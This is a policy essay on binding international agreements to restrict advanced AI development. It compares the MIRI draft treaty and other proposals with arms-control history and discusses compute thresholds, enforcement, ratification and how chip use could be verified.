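| Hotline, 1963 | Messages between Washington and Moscow | No need | Both sides have upgraded it since |
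| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons, for all but five states | IAEA inspectors | In force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | The US withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | In force, despite massive Soviet cheating |
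| INF Treaty, 1987 | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | The US withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Inspectors from its own organisation | In force, though Syria broke it |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, shared data and inspectors | Expired in February 2026 |

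In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open up their country and stop their own bomb project while the Americans were still armed, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm in return for a promise. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

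A freeze on advanced AI would raise the same problem. It would keep China behind until the United States gave something up, but the United States would not want to give up its lead before it could check what China was doing.

Fear led to agreement more easily when neither side had to give anything up. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* describes the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as the first impetus for true nuclear arms control. During the crisis, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. That summer they also banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

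Fear of nuclear war led the United States and the Soviet Union to accept only limits they could check from a distance. The hotline between them didn't slow the arms race, and both countries went on to build many more missiles.

### Limits that satellites could check

In 1964, American officials did not think they could verify a proposed freeze on missiles without inspections, and privately they didn't want Soviet inspectors in American factories. Within a few years, each side could use spy satellites to count the other's silos and submarines without inspections. The satellites could not show how many missiles there were, so SALT I limited launchers. Each side then fitted more warheads to each missile, and the total number of warheads kept rising. A treaty that limited only AI chips could similarly push developers towards better algorithms.

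Governments can want the same treaty for different reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. He shows that the Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. An AI agreement might appeal more to the United States and China if it helped them stay ahead of other countries, but those countries would then have less reason to join.

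### What inspectors achieved

The INF Treaty shows how a better method of inspection can make a deal possible. The missiles it covered were carried on launchers that could move at night, so satellites weren't enough to verify compliance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that the United States couldn't accept such inspections either. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors demand to see even a breakfast-cereal factory.

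The negotiators settled on much narrower inspections, with permanent monitoring at one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory made a legal missile that closely resembled a banned one. Inspectors could tell them apart with an X-ray sensor at the gate, which measured the second stage without anyone opening the container. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that much of their armed forces' secrecy served to hide incompetence. When a general warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", his political colleagues outvoted him.

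Good inspections can't save a deal that one party no longer wants, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) shows with the case of Iran. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. UN sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The inspectors found that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then began to breach the limits.

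The 2015 deal also reflected the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman point out that it allowed close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. Iran had some reason to worry, since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

Inspectors also depend on others to punish violations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they can enter a suspected site at 12 hours' notice, and the state can't refuse. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria. The United States and China could use their vetoes to block action over an AI treaty.

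The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union began a secret weapons programme in 1973, the year after signing, which eventually employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned its full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and another in 1992. If outsiders could miss a programme of that size for so long, they could also miss a secret AI project that needed only a few hundred researchers.

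In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. An American ambassador said that a country could still cheat by hiding its work at undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues also cite concerns about commercial secrets. The proposal was thus too intrusive for American companies but still too weak to reassure Washington, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict for a technology with so many civilian uses.

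### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 delivery vehicles each, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Inspections stopped during the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before.

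New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant says the two governments had no tacit understanding. It reports that Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits on warheads and delivery systems for a time. The United States wasn't interested, because it didn't want to restrict itself while China was expanding its arsenal.

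China won't accept limits yet either. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China wants those two countries to cut their arsenals first. As in 1946, the countries disagree about who should go first. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks.

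Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that the three leaders set no timetable. Their declaration may still matter, since Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later. But Gorbachev was then pursuing reforms that made him willing to accept inspections, and neither Xi nor Putin has shown similar interest.

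Agreements that don't limit weapons have lasted better. Kommersant notes that a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war is still in force, although the limits on American and Russian arsenals have all ended. The two governments can keep it without worrying about what weapons China builds.

### The treaties that nobody made

A list of treaties is a misleading sample because it leaves out most of the deals rivals couldn't make. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It also says the US government tends to overlook cheating to keep the arms control process going.

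Several treaties fit this argument. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and the ABM Treaty limited defences that neither superpower knew how to make effective. But the argument doesn't explain the INF Treaty, which covered new missiles that both sides valued. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that the Cold War agreements arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. That may be true, but we can't check how the arms race would have gone without them.

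Coe and Vaynman avoid part of this problem by comparing failed negotiations with later successes on similar subjects. Monitoring improved between the 1964 freeze proposal and SALT I, and again between the two rounds of INF talks. But the Soviet Union, which a freeze would have left behind in 1964, had largely caught up in missiles by 1972, and Gorbachev came to power between the INF rounds. Better monitoring probably helped in both cases, but these comparisons can't show that it was enough by itself.

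The sceptics' argument is strong against a general limit on AI, because the US and Chinese governments both consider the technology critical. It is weaker against a ban on systems that nobody could control, if both governments fear such systems.

### Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI

Wasil and colleagues studied five arrangements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. They draw several lessons for AI:

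- An agreement needs strong verification, but states will accept intrusive checks only in proportion to the danger they see.
- Leading powers usually get a guaranteed voice. States with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board.
- Members need benefits as well as duties, such as the IAEA's help with civilian nuclear power.
- The rules and the technical staff have to keep up with the technology.
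- An international body may have to rely on other institutions for enforcement.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has struggled to keep its export controls up to date because it makes every decision by consensus. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has obstructed updates to the lists of controlled goods, so other members have adopted their own controls outside the group. AI rules that needed every member's consent for each change would quickly go out of date.

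Wasil and colleagues contrast the well-inspected nuclear and chemical agreements with the weak biological one, but the difference in verification comes partly from the technologies. If governments had insisted on strict inspections for biology in 1972, they might not have agreed on a convention at all.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, so governments have good reason to doubt that a third party could keep their secrets. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to find agreement easier. Private companies own most American data centres and a free press reports on them, so inspections there might reveal less new information to a rival. China is more secretive and would probably see more risk in letting inspectors in, as the Soviet Union did.

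Nuclear agreements have been easier to check because a bomb needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which only large plants can make, and only slowly. Turning the material into a weapon is a much smaller job, which an army could do at any of its bases and disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a ban on production to need less intrusive inspections than a ban on the final step. The best AI chips are similar to fissile material in that only a few firms can make them and a large training run needs thousands.

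The analogy is weaker once the chips leave the factory. They give off no radiation, companies buy them in huge numbers for ordinary business, and newer chips replace them within years. Plutonium also stays inside the bomb, so inspectors who can account for all of a country's plutonium know it has no hidden plutonium bombs. A chip doesn't become part of the model it trains, and a company can train one model, wipe its records and use the same chips for another. A count of chips therefore shows how much a country could train but not what it has trained.

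A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy them without removing the original, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

Algorithms are more like bomb designs. Many countries have the scientists to design a basic bomb but no fissile material for it. A better design may need less material, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI, so governments might have to keep tightening any limit on chips as algorithms improve.

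Biological weapons are the closer precedent for models that developers have already released, because anyone with a sample of a germ can grow more of it, just as anyone with a copy of a model can make more copies. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no inspectors after half a century.

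## What a binding agreement on advanced AI would have to contain

No past treaty is a complete model for an AI agreement, so drafters have to start from the fears that keep governments racing. A government won't stop unless it expects its rival to stop too, and it will soon resume racing if it thinks the rival is cheating or an outsider is catching up.

| Part of the agreement | Fear it answers |
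|---|---|
| Parties and entry into force | Being the only one to stop |
| Forbidden and licensed training | A rival's decisive lead, or a system nobody can control |
| Limits on research | Better algorithms that make the training limits useless |
| An institution | A rival that judges its own compliance |
| Dispute settlement | A misunderstanding that ends in an attack |
| Graded penalties | Cheating that goes unpunished, or a small breach that leads to war |
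| Treatment of outsiders | A country that never joined and builds the forbidden system |
| Shared benefits | Permanent inferiority |
| Amendment and withdrawal | Outdated rules, or a rival that leaves when it is ready to win |

Some of these provisions work against each other. Harsh penalties deter cheating but make a false accusation more dangerous. An easy exit makes joining safer but makes everyone else's promises less reliable.

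Silja Vöneky, an international lawyer in Freiburg, says in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that lawyers can turn any agreed goal or red line into fairly watertight rules, and that only political will is missing. That seems too optimistic, because many of the hardest political choices appear only when somebody tries to write the rules.

### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the fullest draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and doubt that developers will learn how to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Their agreement would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. They admit that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign.

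Under Article I, each party promises not to build superintelligence, to stop anyone in its territory from building it, and to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. The nuclear powers promised less in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids them to pass on nuclear weapons or help others make them. Scher and colleagues want more because they think a single superintelligence could be fatal to people in every country, wherever it was built.

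Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then have to establish only how much computation someone used and don't have to prove what it was for.

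Article III creates an Executive Council and a technical body that coordinates licensing, tracking and inspections. The Council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy and appoints the head of the technical body. It acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions, so neither needs to fear that the other will take over the institution. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to it signing as a state. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

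Article IV limits training, and Articles V to VII control chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites open to inspectors. Private owners could keep their chips, but any owner would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. The Council could cap chip production to prevent stockpiling.

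Articles VIII and IX restrict research. Article X allows inspections of suspected sites and offers whistleblowers asylum. Under Article XI, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Article XIII provides for testing the medium-sized models that the agreement allows, so officials can see whether they are becoming more dangerous.

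The consensus rule causes trouble when one superpower suspects the other of cheating. Inspecting a suspected site requires the Council's approval, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Either could also stop the Council from finding that it had cheated. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, the two superpowers would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies and on threatening to leave the agreement if refused an inspection.

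The draft would also give the United States and China a great deal of power over everyone else's AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. That is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the treaty's own powers may be the more immediate danger. The technical body would not be very powerful by itself, since it would depend on national intelligence agencies and either superpower could overrule it. Other countries have more reason to object, because they would get a vote on the Council only if the United States and China admitted them.

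### Where to set the limit

Most drafts restrict or forbid training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold and measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

The draft agreement sets three bands of training compute. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must hand over their code and data for review, use only approved methods and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training, with exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Models that already exist have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴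 FLOP, many of them public, so the draft tries to prevent large improvements to these models rather than recall them.

Licensing under these rules would be intrusive. An American company training a medium-sized model would need a Chinese official's signature, and that official could inspect the code. Inspectors would not be allowed to take data away, but they could remember what they read. This is the familiar trade-off in arms control between verifying a rival's compliance and exposing secrets to it.

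In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the controls in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and plans by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues. These four set very different limits. The table's third column assumes H100 chips run at half their top speed, using low-precision arithmetic.

| Proposal | Ban above | H100 chips needed to reach the limit in 90 days | Some other controls |
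|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | About 130 | Approval before training, chips in monitored sites, export controls |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,300 | Caps on chip production, export controls, checks on cloud customers |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 130,000 | Approval before training, licences, off-switches |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 130,000 | Approval before training, licences, off-switches |

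Scher and colleagues describe their limit as slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest runs, for xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the MIRI limit and half of the highest limit in the table. Epoch had earlier found that the computation in frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the start of 2026, and companies have already done runs that all four proposals would forbid. Outsiders can't be sure, because many developers don't publish the figures.

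A high limit is easier to enforce, because 130,000 chips are hard to hide, and it does not affect most of the economy, but it becomes outdated sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and about 130 chips could then train it in three months.

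The lower the limit, the more of AI's benefits people lose. The MIRI draft would still let people use existing models and build specialised ones, but they would lose whatever better general models could have done for medicine or the economy. Whether a halt is worth this loss depends mostly on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a ten-year halt lowered the chance of human extinction by 5 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, this would save 400 million lives on average, or 40 million for each year of the halt. About 60 million people die every year, so the forgone AI would have to prevent two-thirds of all deaths during the halt to save as many lives. If the halt lowered the chance by only 0.1 points, preventing one death in 75 would be enough. This calculation leaves out future generations and all benefits and harms other than deaths, but it explains why people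 who disagree about the risk also disagree about a ban.

### Limits on research

If better algorithms can substitute for more chips, a limit on chips alone won't restrain AI development for long. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and ways to train models outside monitored sites. Officials would classify such work as controlled or prohibited. Researchers would have to report controlled work, and parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

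Sudden advances are a concern as well as steady ones. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, a gain that would have taken nearly two years at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need very few chips and make the training limits irrelevant.

Research limits will be hard to define. The draft permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, but a chemist who finds a way to train a drug model with a tenth of the computation may also have found a way to train general models with less computation. Research limits also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, because they may restrict free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.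 In 1979 the government sued a magazine, The Progressive, to stop it from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violates the right to free speech.

Control is more feasible because few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could also offer them other work. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad.

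### Penalties and the use of force

Miles Brundage proposes that states agree on safety standards for AI and enforce them with penalties that increase with the danger of the breach. Countries could keep developing AI as long as they met the standards.

The better inspectors are at catching cheats, the milder the penalties needed to deter cheating. Suppose cheating is worth 10 points to a state that gets away with it. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 10 points. If they catch nine in ten, a penalty of slightly more than 1 point is enough, and other countries are more likely to impose a mild penalty because it costs them less. But if successful cheating would bring a decisive advantage worth 1,000 points, the penalty must exceed 111 points even when inspectors catch nine in ten. Sanctions might not be enough, and the agreement would then need to make sure that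 cheating fails.

Vöneky distinguishes fines for breaking rules from liability for damage. She thinks governments still need to settle whether a company, its state or both must pay when an AI system causes serious harm across a border. Liability works better for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face than for catastrophes.

The last resort in the MIRI draft is to stop a project by whatever means are necessary. Article XII says self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" and refers to Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Most such actions would also be preventive rather than pre-emptive. A government that relied on the clause to justify an attack would therefore have a weak legal argument under existing law.

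Scher and colleagues expect countries to try diplomacy and sanctions first, and they hope that deadlines of hours or days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. A party can also complain that another has misused Protective Actions. These steps make a war by mistake less likely than it would be without an agreement, because the accused state gets a chance to explain. They help much less if the accused state is a nuclear power that is in fact cheating. Using force against it could start the war that the agreement is meant to prevent, so the threat of force is credible mainly against weaker countries.

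### Outsiders and the country that is behind

A halt has to cover nearly every country that could build the forbidden system. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The agreement therefore shouldn't take effect until at least the United States and China have ratified it. Requiring many more countries to ratify it would give each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests still isn't in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and some of them haven't ratified it.

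Under international law, a treaty can't bind a state that hasn't consented to it, so members can only put pressure on outsiders. In the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Sales of other advanced chips, such as those in smartphones, would need authorisation. A country that joined could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a similar bargain, a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on existing export controls to keep advanced chips from spreading.

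If countries had to join the agreement to get chips, many would see this as coercion, since they would have little say in the rules. Countries that join may still not comply. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* argues that participants should gain more from following the rules than from secretly breaking them. Access to chips meets this condition only if a country that cheats would lose access and can't make enough chips of its own.

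China's more specific objection is that a freeze would lock in the American lead. Under the MIRI draft, American companies could keep running their best existing models, while Chinese companies could not legally train anything comparable. The ban on better chips and chip manufacturing might also stop China from catching up in both, depending on whether officials counted matching what others had already done as an "advancement".

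But the draft would give China something valuable in return. Sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, so the United States would have to lift most of its current restrictions on selling them to China. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need the Council's consent. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, presumably meaning its chance to extend that lead. So each country could plausibly say that the deal favoured the other. If chips weren't enough to persuade China, the United States could also offer access to its existing models, though some of these could also be used as weapons.

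### Rival designs

A treaty could also let development continue until somebody decides it has become too dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out such a plan, which Existential Risk Observatory summarises in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* Government AI safety institutes would assess the risks, including loss of control, and development would pause if they found these unacceptable. Governments could sign without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but they would have to trust the institutes. Chinese officials, for example, might suspect CAISI, which belongs to the US government, of finding Chinese models unacceptable and American ones safe.

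Scher and colleagues also think that waiting is too risky. A company might discover that a model is dangerous only after training it, and officials would then have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. The ban's supporters share this concern. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that research on controlling AI is falling far behind AI's abilities. A conditional treaty looks better than a ban only if dangerous abilities appear gradually and tests reveal them in time.

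Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's "AI cartel" would require less of its members. Leading states and companies would cooperate to keep military systems recognisable, without opening all their AI to each other's inspectors. Members could also keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, but only if none of them released equally capable open-weight models, which are part of China's appeal to developing countries. A cartel would not by itself stop its members from racing each other.

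Lawyers writing for the website Just Security have taken a different approach. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Rules about the development process would go out of date more slowly than a compute limit set in FLOP. But a company could follow a careful process and still build a system it can't control, so the rules would also need to specify when the company must stop.

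Countries that don't build frontier AI could also act without waiting for the superpowers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to companies that test models before release and accept independent audits. This might improve the products companies sell abroad, but it would have much less effect on a model that a company or an army kept for its own use.

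Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose a universal peace treaty that would restrain war rather than AI. It is meant to reduce the danger that a state would use superintelligence to conquer others, or that a superintelligence would itself make war. Governments that trusted the treaty would have less reason to fear a rival's lead. But the UN Charter already forbids aggressive war, and a state with a decisive advantage could break the new treaty as easily as the Charter. The treaty would also do nothing to stop a company from losing control of its AI system.

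### How an agreement becomes binding

A signed treaty usually doesn't bind a state until the state ratifies it. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so even a treaty that every Democrat supported would need Republican votes. The nuclear test ban treaty failed in the Senate in 1999 with only 48 votes in favor. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties and is unlikely to refuse one that the party leadership has approved.

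A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with SALT I, and presidents make some agreements alone. Either kind can bind the United States under international law as fully as a treaty. An agreement made by the president alone would be quickest, but American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for significant limits on armaments, and opponents could argue that this covers advanced AI. Congress would probably have to pass laws anyway to make private companies comply, as it did for chemical weapons in 1998. If the government took chips from their owners, the Constitution would require it to pay for them.

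States can also start with a framework convention, which sets general goals and procedures, and add specific duties in later protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a hybrid for AI, with a wide scope from the start and specific obligations wherever states already agree. Scher and colleagues suggest working up to their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Both approaches make the first step easier, but governments may take it and then stop. Delay matters more for AI than for most subjects because the number of chips to track keeps growing.

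Some lawyers think states already have a duty to regulate AI. Vöneky argues that human rights law requires states to protect the right to life as well as respect it, and therefore to reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear. The website Just Security has also published an argument that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology. It cites, for example, the International Court of Justice's finding that the rules on force and armed conflict apply to all kinds of weapons.

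Binding rules can also arise without a treaty, through customary law, if states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* asks whether the many declarations and standards on AI are starting to form such a custom. A custom limiting frontier training seems unlikely to form soon, since the two countries that matter most are still racing. A general duty to reduce risk is a reason to negotiate a treaty, but it can't replace one because it doesn't set a limit on training FLOP or give inspectors the right to enter a data centre.

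An agreement of any legal form needs a way to update its rules. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The thresholds can therefore change without every member's agreement, although either superpower could still block a lasting change.

Withdrawal is harder to arrange safely. States rarely accept a security treaty they can never leave, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice. A country with a million H100 chips running at half speed could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days, well within that notice period, if its engineers could make all the chips work together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips leaves little time to react to a withdrawal, whereas a country might need a decade or more to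 rebuild if governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain. They still prefer to keep the chips because of their peaceful uses. The draft's possible safeguards include remote off-switches under the Council's control, but both governments would first have to be sure that nobody could use the switches to shut down their economy.

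## Whether compliance could be checked

Neither superpower is likely to give up its chance of winning the race unless it can check that the other has done the same. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that wherever there are enough chips to break an agreement, somebody has to monitor them. This involves three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips.

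Researchers disagree about how soon governments could do all this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about an agreement needed very soon, because they think inspectors inside data centres can often make up for missing technology. The researchers disagree partly about what governments would tolerate. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will have secrets on the same kinds of computers, so they look for methods that reveal almost nothing.

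The table combines rough estimates from both works with those in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers.

| Method | What it can check | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Now, if governments let them in |
| Devices beside the chips | What the chips are computing | In several months to three years |
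| New security features inside chips | What the chips are computing and where they are | In at least two years, plus more than a year to replace most older chips |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Within a year |
| Satellites | Whether there are large undeclared sites | Now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Any kind of cheating | Now |

These waiting times begin only when serious work starts. In April 2026, Harack still estimated in *AI Verification* that a complete system was a few years away.

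### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips and their owners keep records, because a count of chips doesn't show what they have computed. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the piece of the AI model in the chip's memory and store a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy. The owner would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

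Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the stored codes and ask the owner for the transcripts that explain them. They could repeat parts of the training to test whether the process described in a transcript produces the model that was in the chip's memory. A genuine transcript would show how much computation the run used, and an owner's failure to produce one would suggest a violation.

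Checking a random sample of chips takes far less work than checking them all. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, each check would have a 1% chance of picking one of them, and 230 checks would have a 90% chance of picking at least one. Shavit estimated that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors by his formula, because smaller runs use fewer chips.

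Several parts of the scheme don't work yet. Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same result, so inspectors need a way to tell harmless differences from a forged transcript. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for now. Owners also won't want to show a rival their data and models.

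Confidential computing, which Nvidia's recent AI chips support, may help with secrecy. It lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps hidden from the other, so they learn only the result. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tested it with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

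If chipmakers built stronger security into new chips, China would have to trust that Nvidia had not hidden anything in its chips, and the United States would have to trust the same of Huawei, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Separate devices beside the chips avoid much of this problem. They can record the data that passes between chips or measure how much power the chips use. They don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both governments could help make them and take samples apart. Engineers could also add them to chips already in use.

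Harack and colleagues describe how such devices could work with a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard. While the chips run, the devices produce codes that match the data but don't reveal it. The owner later brings the data to the neutral centre, where a program checks that the data matches the codes and tests whether the computation broke any rules. The program reports the result and deletes the data. The tests can also stay secret, which makes it harder for the owner to prepare a model just to pass them. If this worked, it would greatly reduce the risk of inspections exposing military secrets, a risk that has prevented many arms control agreements. But the system can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, which is a serious gap now that AI agents use them routinely.

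Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler control that doesn't require anyone to show their code. Engineers could put chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

As a last resort, inspectors can switch the chips off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could keep monitored chips within the rules even if the limit on training were lowered a lot, although it would cost more.

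### Bringing new chips under monitoring

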